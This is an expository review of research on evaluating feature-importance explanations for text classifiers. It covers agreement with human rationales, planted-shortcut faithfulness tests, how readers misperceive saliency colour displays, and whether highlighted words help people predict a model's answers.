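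Suppose a person marks "circuit" as the reason a post belongs in the electronics group. There are four possible cases:

| The model relies on | The explanation marks | Is it faithful? | Does it match the person's mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "circuit" (sound model) | "circuit" | Yes | Yes |
| "circuit" (sound model) | "Kolstad" | No | No |
| "Kolstad" (flawed model) | "Kolstad" | Yes | No |
| "Kolstad" (flawed model) | "circuit" | No | Yes |

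Comparing an explanation with the words a person marked as important gives the right result when the model is sound. But if the model is flawed, an explanation that exposes the flaw gets a low score and one that hides it gets a high score. People often want an explanation because they suspect a flaw, which is when human marks are least reliable as a test.

With a real model, it can be hard to tell which row applies. Sen and colleagues compared their workers' highlights with the attention weights of neural networks, which set how much each position in the text contributes to the network's summary of it. For 50-word reviews, a network that read the text in both directions scored about 0.69 when compared with individual workers, not far below the workers' agreement with each other. A network that read only forwards scored about 0.58, although it was almost as accurate (91% against 93%). In negative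 reviews, the forward-only network put its highest weights on more than twice as many positive words as negative ones.

This network may really have relied on odd words, or its attention weights may have been a poor explanation, since in such a network the representation of each word also carries information about the words before it. The human highlights can't show which is true. Sen and colleagues claim only that attention can resemble a human explanation, and accept that it isn't faithful.

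Researchers can also train a model so that its explanations agree more with people. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) describes a text classifier whose attention was trained on human rationales. Online workers judged that its explanations supported its decisions better than those of a classifier trained without rationales. Their ratings would look the same whether the training changed what the classifier relied on or only where its attention weights fell. For explanations written in sentences, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also treats faithfulness as one dimension of quality, and plausibility and usefulness to people as another.

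Plausibility and faithfulness can rank the same methods in opposite orders. El Zini and colleagues tested LIME, a Shapley approximation and anchors on eight sentiment classifiers. Anchors, which looks for a few words whose presence is enough to determine the model's answer, agreed best with the words people had marked. But when the researchers gave each classifier only the words a method had picked, anchors did worst on six of the eight. BERT, for example, classified 67% of the sentences correctly from the anchors' words and about 93% from LIME's.

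That is suggestive, but the test of faithfulness was loose. It counted correct labels, whereas a faithful explanation should make the classifier give its original answer again, even when that answer was wrong.

### When agreement with people is informative

The table also suggests a reason to use human rationales. If researchers have separate evidence that a model is sound, a poor match between an explanation and the human rationales counts against the explanation.

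Grammar provides such a case. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because "children" is plural, and the nearer noun "telescope" doesn't affect it. Earlier researchers had found that a neural network could predict whether an English verb is singular or plural more than 99% of the time from the words before it. A network could hardly do this without using the subject, so Poerner and colleagues expected a good explanation to give the subject the highest score. There are exceptions, since a word like "few" can also indicate that the verb will be plural.

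Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, ranked the subject as the most important word in 86% to 91% of the sentences where the network was right. LIMSSE, a version of LIME that tests runs of at most six words, did so in only 62% to 67%. Always choosing the last word before the verb would have done about as well as LIMSSE. Because its runs are so short, LIMSSE can't detect a link between a verb and a distant subject.

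For most tasks, the evidence that a model reasons as people do is much weaker. Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, studied a BERT classifier that classifies the opinion about one aspect of a product or restaurant, such as the service, with 84.6% accuracy. When they hid everything in the reviews except the words that people had marked as expressing the relevant opinion, and retrained the classifier, its accuracy rose to 90.1%.

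Wagner and Foster conclude that the original classifier was not making full use of the words people marked. But part of the gain may have come from fully hidden sentences. Annotators marked nothing in sentences that expressed no opinion, so a completely hidden sentence was a clue that the answer was "neutral".

When Wagner and Foster hid the quarter of the words that LIME ranked highest and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 69.3%, no better than when they hid the whole review. When they hid the human-marked words instead, accuracy was still 78.1%, partly because many sentences contained opinions about other aspects. The words LIME ranked highest held nearly all the useful information, yet LIME's overlap with the human marks was only about 60% at best.

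Much of that mismatch had harmless causes. LIME had to select a fixed share of each sentence, while people marked as much or as little as they liked. Overlap rose above 80% when the human marks were used to set the length of LIME's selection. LIME also picked words like "service", which express no opinion but which the classifier needs to find the right one. An explanation can therefore be fairly faithful and still score moderately against human rationales.

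### Planting a known cause

A safer way to check an explanation is to change the data so that the model has to rely on something the researchers chose. Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of birds and also with text. For the text, they randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative.

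Because the labels were random, a model could do better than chance only by using articles such as "the", and the trained model was right more than 97% of the time. No human annotator would mark "the" as the reason a beer review is positive, so human rationales would have been useless for checking explanations of this model.

The articles were the only words that mattered, but they received 8.6% of the model's total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The average over eleven training runs was 10.3%.

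Zhou and colleagues had more success with models that select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. The models did worse when only the articles in one half of each review were linked to the label, and some also selected articles from the irrelevant half.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented words instead. In the simplest version, one invented word meant a positive label and another meant a negative one. In a harder version, both words appeared and their order determined the label. Models trained on data with these shortcuts classified nearly 100% of the planted test examples correctly, while models trained on the original data classified 50% correctly. This confirmed that the shortcuts were responsible for the higher accuracy.

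Bastings and colleagues then checked how many of the planted words each method ranked at the top. These are the results for film-review sentences, with 1 as a perfect score. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
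| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Gradient size worked almost perfectly for BERT but found only about half of the ordered pairs for the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave nearly the opposite results. On the single-word shortcut, averaging the gradient's entries instead of measuring its overall size cut BERT's score from 0.99 to about 0.4. A method that passes a test with one planted cause may therefore fail with another model or a slightly more complicated cause.

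Poerner and colleagues used a method that does not change the training data. They shuffled sentences from different newsgroup posts, joined them in groups of ten, and had a classifier assign each mixture to a topic. If the classifier chose electronics, the word that the explanation scored highest should come from an electronics post. The explanation method LIMSSE passed this test 83% to 89% of the time, depending on the network, compared with about 21% for a random choice of word. Scoring words by the size of the gradient passed 79% of the time on one type of network but only 25% to 47% on the other four.

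This gives a weaker guarantee than random labels do, because a sentence from an electronics post might have nothing to do with electronics, and the classifier might have relied on a word from somewhere else. But it needs no human marks, and the sentences stay grammatical.

Poerner and colleagues also scored the methods against words that a person had marked in 188 posts. Again, LIMSSE and relevance propagation did well, and the size of the gradient did badly on four of the five networks. The marked words gave much the same broad ranking, presumably because these classifiers mostly relied on ordinary topic words, with exceptions such as Kolstad's surname. The human benchmark alone would not have been enough to show this.

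Tests with planted causes show only whether a method can find one artificial cause, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that methods might do better on natural data. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because there is little reason to trust a method with subtler causes if it misses the only words a model could have used.

### Language models that mark their own reasons

Language models can now mark the words behind their own answers, which makes their choices especially easy to compare with people's. Brandl and Eberle asked four fairly small open models to classify a text and list the words that supported the answer. On English film reviews, agreement with human rationales was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on Cohen's kappa. On news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 and was highest for topics with obvious keywords, such as excessive overtime. On climate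 claims, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

The climate figures are low, but the human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.36, so no model could be expected to match them much better than that.

Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness on the film reviews and the forced-labour articles, by hiding words and measuring how far the model's preference for its answer fell. Hiding the first few words from the models' own lists had at least as large an effect as hiding the words people had marked, and usually a larger effect than hiding the words chosen by gradient-based methods. Those methods often gave their highest scores to formatting, such as a marker that opens the text. Models may well need such markers to process their input, but no person would list one as a reason.

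The comparison with gradient-based methods was not quite equal. Brandl and Eberle sorted the words in the human and model lists by how much damage hiding them did, and hid the most damaging first. For the gradient-based methods, they used each method's own order. When they hid the models' words in random order, the early drop was much less pronounced.

More capable models seem to do better on both measures. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer, then checked whether the answer changed when the models were given the edited text. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also more often edited words that people had marked as evidence. This supports using human rationales as a rough guide to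 progress across models, at least for judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

But the two measures moved in opposite directions when Kalyvas and colleagues changed the prompt and kept the same models and texts. When they told a model to identify the key evidence before editing, its edits matched the human rationales better but changed its answer less often. Someone judging only by the human rationales would have chosen the prompt that gave the less faithful explanations.

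## Do people read displayed importance scores correctly?

Readers could misread importance scores even if the scores were perfectly faithful to the model. Most tools display scores as colour, with a deeper shade for a higher score, and readers judge from the shades how much each word mattered to the model. A reader who took a long word to be more important than a short word of the same shade would be wrong about the model, even with faithful scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether readers make such mistakes.

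### An experiment with random scores

Schuff and colleagues recruited 50 online workers and told them that a model was classifying the sentiment of customer reviews. Each worker saw the same 150 short sentences in a different order, with the words shaded in various strengths of red. For one randomly chosen word in each sentence, the worker rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. The researchers discarded 58 of the 7,500 ratings because the word was unusually long or the worker took a minute or more to answer.

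The scores were random and different for each worker, not produced by a model. A real explanation of a sentiment classifier would usually show "amazing" in dark red and "the" in a pale shade. If workers then rated "amazing" higher, nobody could tell whether they were responding to the colour or to the word. Random scores separate the two effects, because "the" is dark red as often as "amazing" is. They also cover the whole range of shades evenly. Many of them make no sense, but real models also sometimes rely on things that make no sense.

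There is no correct rating from 1 to 7 for a medium red, so Schuff and colleagues checked whether the same shade got higher ratings on some words than on others. If workers read only the colour, the word's length or meaning should make no difference.

The raw ratings can't show this clearly, partly because some people give high numbers to everything. Schuff and colleagues therefore used a generalised additive mixed model, a statistical method that separates the influences on each rating. In outline, it treats the importance a person perceives as a sum:

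perceived importance = f₁(score) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant + sentence

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The participant term accounts for a person's habit of rating high or low and how strongly that person responds to colour. The sentence term does the same for each sentence. Cut-off points then turn the sum into a rating from 1 to 7. In this study the cut-offs ran from −1 to 9.22, so one step on the rating scale corresponded to about 2 units of the sum.

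### The score matters most, but other things count too

The score had by far the largest effect. In graphs from *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* (Schuff, 2024), going from no colour to full red raised perceived importance by roughly 10 units, nearly the whole rating scale. So the workers did read the display. But five other factors shifted their ratings, each by about 1 unit or less, which is at most half a rating step.

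Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. The rise probably comes from the amount of colour, since a longer word has a larger red box around it. The fall still lacks a full explanation. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and Schuff and colleagues suggest that people who see many shades at once hesitate to call any of them the maximum. Ratings also rose over the 150 sentences, perhaps because workers at first saved high numbers for stronger cases.

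People also gave the same shade a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker. They rated strongly positive or negative words higher than fairly neutral words with the same score.

Each shift is small, but they can add up. A long, emotive word that is the darkest in a short sentence could be rated a point or more higher than a short, neutral word of the same shade in a longer sentence.

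Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German, with 25 people, 3,750 ratings and a model that supposedly checked facts. They then ran a third study, in English, with 60 new people and 9,000 ratings. This time the scores came from applying Integrated Gradients to a real sentiment classifier. Only a third of those ratings used ordinary colouring, because the study also tested two other displays. In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant effect.

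| Influence | Effect on ratings in the first study | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | Much higher for darker words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Higher for longer words, up to about eight characters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Lower in longer sentences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time in the study | Higher later on | Yes | Yes | No |
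| Rank within the sentence | Lower if other words are darker | Yes | No | Yes |
| The word's sentiment | Higher for strongly positive or negative words | Yes | Not tested | No |

Word length was the only factor that distorted people's ratings every time. The German study also found that capital letters, position in the sentence and grammatical role affected ratings. Words in all capitals were rated about one point higher than lower-case words with the same score, though that estimate was very uncertain.

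### Comparing shades and second-guessing the model

Some workers explained their ratings in comments. One counted four shades of red in "Absolutely amazing job!", judged "Absolutely" to be the third darkest and gave it a 3. Another gave "Best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were darker. One worker gave a word the top rating and added, "Now I understand the range of red colors better." People are good at relative judgements, but the display gave them no fixed shade to compare with, so the same red could look important in one sentence and unimportant in the next.

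Workers also seem to have misread very pale words as having no score. One gave a surname the lowest rating and commented that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

In other comments, workers mix the displayed score with their own opinion. In "Room was amazing.", the full stop was red. The worker who rated it couldn't see why a full stop would matter and chose a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Schuff and colleagues think the effect of sentiment has the same cause. When people are asked what was important to the model, they partly answer the easier question of what would be important to them.

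The workers may have doubted the explanation rather than misread it. They had to rate how important they thought the word was to the model, and someone who doubts the explanation could reasonably give a red full stop a middling rating. Random scores would encourage such doubts. The effect of sentiment did not appear in the third study, where the scores came from a real model. That fits this interpretation, although the third study also had fewer ratings with ordinary colouring. A question about the display itself, such as which of two words has the higher score, would distinguish misreading from disbelief. Both can do harm, because a reader who discounts a red full stop won't notice when a model does depend on punctuation.

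### Bars and corrected colours

In the third study, each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colouring, 50 with bar charts and 50 with corrected colours. The bars appeared in an area separate from the text, so a word's length did not affect the size of its bar. The top and bottom of that area gave readers fixed reference points for scores of 1 and 0.

The effect of word length disappeared with bars, which supports the idea that the area of colour had caused it. The effect of rank remained, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed points to reduce it. Bars also lowered ratings overall by about 0.4 of a step, even though the scores were the same.

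The corrected colours relied on the statistical model from the first study. For each word, a program predicted how important readers would think it was and compared this with its prediction for a fixed reference word with the same score. It then made the word paler or darker to close the gap. The program had to repeat this for the whole sentence many times, because changing one word's shade can alter the ranks of the others. In one short sentence thanking a company, it faded "thanks" and darkened the other words.

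Ratings no longer drifted over time, but this is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the drift had not been statistically significant with ordinary colouring in this study either. Word length still distorted the ratings about as badly, though in a different pattern. Most of the other distortions remained under both new displays.

### Neighbouring words

A word's colour can also affect how important the word next to it seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "New York". An explanation method scores "New" and "York" separately, but readers treat them as one name, so a dark "New" might make "York" seem more important than its own shade indicates.

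The study used 150 Wikipedia sentences and a model that supposedly decided whether each sentence was a fact. Sixty-four participants saw random scores, and another 36 saw Shapley values from a real model. Two neighbouring words, such as "ice hockey", counted as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often.

When the scores were random, people rated a medium-shaded word closer to the score of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase. For example, a darker "New" would raise the rating of "York". Words that did not form a phrase with the rated word had the opposite effect, so a word looked less important beside a dark, unrelated one.

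Schuff also shows the size of these effects. Perceived importance varied with the shades of both words. With a left neighbour in the same phrase, it ranged from about 4.5 to 5.5 units. With an unrelated neighbour, it ranged from about 4.75 to 5.35 on the left and from about 4.9 to 5.2 on the right. A right neighbour in the same phrase made practically no difference. If a rating step was worth about 2 units here too, even the largest effect was only about half a step.

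The evidence that neighbouring words affect ratings is weaker than the evidence for word length. Two of the three neighbour effects were barely significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049), although the patterns were similar when Jacovi and colleagues defined phrases in other ways. With the Shapley values, the only significant neighbour effect came from right neighbours in the same phrase, and it raised or lowered ratings depending on the rated word's own score. Neighbours probably influence how people read a score, but we can't predict the direction for a new explanation from these results. Word length and time in the study affected ratings in both groups.

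### Feeling that one understands

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons to doubt that participants who misunderstand a display will notice and say so. The study used a table of loan applications with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The table coloured each feature red or blue according to its Shapley value, and participants could point at a cell to see the exact numbers. They could also invent applicants and see the model's predictions.

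Forty participants worked under supervision by video call, and 107 worked alone online. After exploring the table for up to ten minutes, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. They rated it again after writing a description of how the model worked, after answering eight questions about its predictions, and after seeing how many they had got right.

| | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
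|---|---|---|
| Understanding, after exploring the table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing a description | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct answers out of 8 (guessing: 1.86) | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Psychologists call this pattern the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrate how well they understand something complicated until they have to explain it or use their knowledge. The online group hardly lowered its ratings until it saw its results, so asking people who work alone to explain the model may not be enough to correct their overconfidence.

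Chromik and colleagues report that participants understood the explanations of single applications but could not tell which patterns applied to other applicants, so misreading individual colours was probably not the main problem. The test cannot show whether the Shapley values helped, because everyone who took it had seen them. The online group did rate its understanding higher after seeing the explanations than after seeing the predictions alone (4.33), but a feeling of understanding is a poor substitute for a test.

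### Conclusions the scores don't support

People can also read a score correctly and then infer something it doesn't show. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. In interviews, all nine participants correctly used Shapley values to say which features had mattered most. But four of them also thought a negative Shapley value showed how changing the feature would affect the prediction. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". A Shapley value describes how a feature's current value contributed to the prediction, and increasing the feature's value might make the prediction worse.

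Readers can easily make the same mistake with words. A reader who sees a Shapley value of 0.4 for "hilarious" might expect the probability to fall by 0.4 without that word, but it would not fall at all if the text also contained an interchangeable word like "funniest".

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online with ten questions each. Four could be answered from the displayed explanation. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option on every question. People who saw only feature-importance scores and a short note on their meaning got 67.6% of the answerable questions right, but recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. When the explanation was instead a curve showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies, people recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable questions.

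Extra explanations alone did not help much. Interviewees who saw three kinds of explanation at once often kept their mistaken interpretation and used the new material to support it. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells users why the explanation they have can't answer their question, then shows one that can. Participants used it only before the test. Among those with feature-importance scores, recognition of unanswerable questions rose to 65.7%, compared with 49.7% for a version that only pointed out the limits. Among those with the curves, the full chatbot raised recognition to 60.6%.

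Some of the gain could come from participants being more willing to choose "cannot tell", since the chatbot had shown them that some questions have no answer. But accuracy on the answerable questions also rose in the feature-importance group, to 80.4%, and choosing "cannot tell" more often would not explain that. Both this study and the one by Chromik and colleagues used tables of financial data, so the exact figures may not carry over to text.

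### Telling a bad display from a bad explanation

When participants do badly in a test of an explanation method, the importance scores may be wrong, or the participants may have misread correct scores. So a poor result doesn't show that the method failed unless the researchers have checked that participants could read the display.

Comparing several methods in the same colours only partly solves this, because the distortions favour some words over others. Suppose one method gives its highest scores to long, emotive adjectives, while a more faithful method gives them to punctuation because the model relies on it. Readers will tend to overestimate the importance of the adjectives and underestimate that of the punctuation, so the less faithful method may look more helpful. Gradient-based methods could be at this disadvantage, since they often gave their highest scores to formatting in Brandl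 and Eberle's experiments.

Researchers can check for reading errors because they know which scores they displayed, even when they don't know which scores are correct. Before the main test, they can ask participants which of two words has the higher score, using pairs that differ in length or sentiment. Mistakes suggest a problem with the display. Researchers can also show the same scores to one group as colours and to another as bars. If only the group with bars does well, the scores contained useful information that participants could not read from the colours. Randomising the order of the texts for each participant keeps changes over time from favouring one method. A few questions whose right answer is "cannot tell from this explanation", which Xuan and colleagues recommend, show whether people are reading more into the scores than is there.

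## Do highlighted words let people guess the model's answer?

The simplest way to test highlighted words on people is forward simulation. Researchers show participants a text with its top-scored words highlighted and ask them to guess the model's answer.

### Film reviews and newsgroup messages

Nguyen ran such an experiment in August and September 2017. A small neural network sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It classified 83% of the reviews and 94% of the messages correctly. Online workers saw texts with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed the network's answer. Nguyen chose the words by largest deletion effect, by gradient saliency, by LIME with either 500 or 5,000 altered copies of each text, or, as a baseline, at random.

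Five workers judged each text under each condition, which gave 8,100 judgements of film reviews and 7,200 of newsgroup messages. Workers first had to pass a quiz, and one in five of the texts they saw afterwards was a test question with an obvious answer. Some test questions showed a model making a mistake, to teach workers to predict the model's answer rather than label the text themselves.

| How the highlighted words were chosen | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroups |
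|---|---|---|
| At random | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85% | 76% |
| Largest deletion effects | 87% | 74% |
| Gradient saliency | 85% | 79% |

Random highlights are a weak baseline, however. Nguyen deliberately included many texts that the network got wrong: 62 of the 162 film reviews and 44 of the 144 messages. A worker who ignored the highlights and always gave the text's correct label would have scored 62% on the reviews and 69% on the messages. Workers with random highlights did worse than that, perhaps because the highlights distracted them from the text. Workers who saw words highlighted by deletion effect did better than that strategy by 25 points on the reviews but only 5 on the messages. The experiment had no control without explanations, which would have settled how much the highlights helped.

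### Why the model's mistakes are the revealing cases

When a model is right, someone who understands the text can often guess its answer without any explanation. For one of the two newsgroup topics, workers guessed 66% of the network's correct answers when ten random words were highlighted and 65% when the highlights were the ten words with the largest deletion effects. Judging by those texts alone, the explanation would seem worthless.

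When the model is wrong, a good explanation should lead readers to the model's answer even though the text suggests the correct one. The network had classified some positive film reviews as negative. For these reviews, workers guessed "negative" 36% of the time when ten random words were highlighted, and 78% of the time when the ten words were chosen by deletion effect. A test that includes only texts the model classified correctly would miss most of this difference.

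*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) criticizes the experiment for having no training phase in which workers could learn how the highlights relate to the network's answers. It concludes that the workers probably relied exclusively on their prior knowledge and beliefs. If this means they ignored the highlights, it goes too far, because the highlights often led them to guess an answer that contradicted the text. But they had no experience with this network, so they could interpret a highlighted word only by what it meant to them.

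### True explanations that mislead people

This becomes a problem when a model has learned something odd. The network classified one negative film review as positive, and the words with the largest deletion effects included "unhappy", "quentin" and "clint". It had learned from its training reviews to associate those two first names with praise. The highlights were a fair account of what the network had done, but most workers guessed wrong because they took "unhappy" as negative and the first names as no evidence either way.

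In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained logistic regression classifiers on Amazon product reviews and looked for words that helped predict the rating but seemed neutral or misleading to people. They studied these words with 300 online participants. "Problems", for example, counts towards a positive review because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. "Fit" counts towards a negative one because buyers of car parts mostly mention the fit when it is bad.

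Participants relying only on intuition judged the direction of these words correctly 50% of the time, the same as guessing. People can therefore know that a word is important and still have no idea which answer it supports. Qu and colleagues chose the words for being unintuitive, so the figure doesn't show how common this problem is.

Other participants got extra information. A pie chart showed how many reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative. Some people saw example reviews, and others saw typical phrases, such as "without any problems". People made more correct judgements with the chart, but those who saw only the chart didn't find it more helpful or trustworthy than having no tool, and they struggled to say when the word would be used that way. The chart worked best when combined with reviews or phrases. Nguyen had also suggested showing how often each word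 occurs in each class.

### Scoring explanations by deleting words

Nguyen also calculated two automatic measures for the same explanations, to test whether they predict how well people guess. Both involve deleting words in order of importance score, highest first.

The switching point is the share of the text that has to go before the model changes its answer:

switching point = words deleted when the answer changes ÷ words in the text

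A low value is good, because it means that the explanation found words the answer depended on. The second measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), uses the model's probabilities. Write f(x) for the probability of the original answer on the full text, and f(x without 1…k) for its probability after deleting the top k words. Then for one text:

AOPC = [ (f(x) − f(x without 1)) + … + (f(x) − f(x without 1…K)) ] ÷ (K + 1)

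Nguyen deleted up to K = 10 words and averaged the result over all texts. A high value is good because it means the probability fell quickly.

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on a 20-word review. Deleting the top word lowers it to 0.8, the top two to 0.6, and the top three to 0.4, so the answer changes to "negative". The switching point is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. With K = 3, the AOPC is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.225.

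On film reviews, these measures ranked the methods much as people did. The average switching point was 68% of words deleted for random words, 20% for LIME with 500 copies, and between 6% and 7% for the other three methods. The measures agreed less with people on newsgroups. The switching point was 53% for LIME with 500 copies and 27% for the ranking by deletion effect, yet people guessed equally well with either.

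The measures were much worse at predicting which individual explanations would help. Nguyen correlated them with the share of workers who correctly guessed the network's answer for each text, separately for each combination of true label and network's answer. The strongest correlation was 0.37, for AOPC on positive film reviews that the network had called negative, and most were below 0.3. When the network correctly classified texts on one of the newsgroup topics, explanations that scored better on either deletion measure tended to go with less accurate guesses.

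For example, the network confidently assigned a message from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "seminary", which were all more common in the Christianity group. Deleting a few of them changed the answer, so the switching point was good. But the workers could see from the text that the message came from an atheist group, and the highlighted words gave them little reason to expect the network to choose Christianity.

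The network's confidence complicates the comparison. When a network is very sure of its answer, it takes more deletions to change it, which makes the explanation look worse. Yet people guess better when the network is sure, presumably because those texts are clearer. Nguyen therefore fitted a regression that takes confidence into account. For film reviews:

share of correct guesses = 0.47 − 0.37 × switching point + 0.34 × network's confidence + an adjustment for the type of text

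If the switching point rises by 10 percentage points and nothing else changes, the formula predicts about 4 points fewer correct guesses, so the measure contains information about how useful an explanation is. But the formula accounts for only 18% of the variation between cases (R² = 0.18), and the version with AOPC accounts for only 13%.

Some of the unexplained variation is due to chance. With five workers per case, the share of correct guesses can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Even if every explanation gave people an 80% chance of guessing correctly, the observed shares would have a standard deviation of about 18 points. The true relationship is therefore probably stronger than the measured one, though that can't explain the correlations with the wrong sign.

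### Making explanations worse on purpose

Nguyen also checked whether the human test could detect a bad explanation. Nguyen took the ten film-review words that gradient saliency ranked highest, replaced two, four, six or eight of them with random words, and collected new judgements. The percentages below combine the results for all types of text.

| Words replaced out of ten | AOPC | Correct guesses |
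|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 76% |
| 6 | 0.09 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 65% |

Both figures fall at every step, and even two bad words out of ten cause a drop of about 6 points. This is good evidence that the test is sensitive to the quality of the highlights, at least on film reviews, where important words usually lead people and the model to the same answer. But random words are a crude error, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice if a method replaced the words the model used with equally emotive words it didn't use.

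### Showing only the highlighted words

Nguyen's workers could read the whole text, so it's hard to know how much they relied on the highlights. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed workers only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words with the highest scores and replaced each remaining word with a dot. The workers then chose a label or "I don't know". The model was BERT, and the texts were film reviews and news items on four topics. In all, 800 people took part, and five judged each display.

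Integrated Gradients did best. When workers saw only the five words it ranked highest in a correctly classified film review, the majority chose the right label for 74% of the reviews, compared with 30% for LIME and 25% for random words. Lu and colleagues combined the results for all five display sizes into one score, and LIME came last on both collections, slightly behind random words. Yet in figures from earlier work with BERT on film reviews, LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the methods they compared.

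The experimental set-up may partly explain why people and automatic measures appear to contradict each other completely. The automatic scores came from a different experiment. Lu and colleagues also ran LIME with its software's default settings, and Nguyen had found that LIME depends heavily on how many altered copies it makes. In Nguyen's experiment, LIME was far better than random highlights. LIME may therefore do worse than chance with some settings and well with others.

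Showing more words did not always help. Lu and colleagues call a text a "flip" if people label it correctly from a few words but incorrectly from more. With Integrated Gradients, 28 of the 100 film reviews and 15 of the 100 news items were flips. In one negative review, workers were right with 5 or 10 words and wrong with 20, 30 or 40, possibly because the added words included "well". Nguyen's results suggest the same for film reviews, where workers guessed 88% of the answers with the top ten words by deletion effect and 85% with the top twenty.

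Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with texts that BERT had misclassified, but they still counted a response as correct only if it matched the true label. A low score could therefore mean that the explanation was good, because it led people to the model's wrong label, but it could also mean that people chose "I don't know" or that the texts were difficult. Scores for five random words from news items fell from 46% to 15%, which suggests that difficulty was part of the reason. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) had used a better rule for a similar task, giving credit to an explanation of a wrong answer when people guessed the same wrong answer.

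### Sentences instead of words

Isolated words lose their context, so highlighting whole sentences might work better. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared highlighted words, highlighted sentences and no explanation. People judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether Wikipedia articles had a promotional tone. The groups with highlights saw 10% of each text highlighted.

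| | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, correct labels | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia articles, correct labels | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Wikipedia articles, average time for the survey | 38 minutes | 52 minutes | 34 minutes |

Zafar and colleagues asked people for the true label rather than the model's answer, because the model was nearly always right. The results therefore show whether highlights help people label texts, which is a slightly different question. On film reviews, people were less accurate with either kind of highlight than with none. In both tasks, they were more accurate with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each person labelled 50 texts, so the groups contained only 12 to 15 people, and one careless participant could have changed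 the averages noticeably.

The automatic measure gave the opposite ranking. Zafar and colleagues in effect calculated the switching point, which for film reviews was 15% with words and 61% with sentences. The measure puts sentences at a disadvantage by design, since deleting a sentence to remove one important word also deletes all the unimportant words around it. Important words were also scattered through the text, so nearly every sentence might have to be deleted before the answer changed. None of this matters to a reader, who may need the surrounding words to understand the important one.

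### Do automatic measures predict usefulness for images?

The largest experiment on this question, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), used pictures. The 1,150 participants studied pictures along with a model's answers, then predicted the model's answers for new pictures. While learning, some saw heatmaps of the important areas and others saw no explanation.

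In one task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After the last of three training sessions, people correctly predicted 63% of its answers without explanations and 84% with the best type of heatmap. Heatmaps also helped with a model that classified leaves. None of the six explanation methods helped with a model that often confused two species of fox.

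Colin and colleagues compared these results with a deletion measure, which removes the most important pixels and records how far the model's score falls. The measure did not predict which methods would help people. If anything, the relationship was negative, and the least useful methods in the husky and leaf tasks were among the best by deletion. With only six methods, and two tasks where any of them helped, a negative relationship could easily be chance, but a strong positive one would probably have shown up. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also found that automatic measures correlated poorly with how well people and an image classifier performed together.

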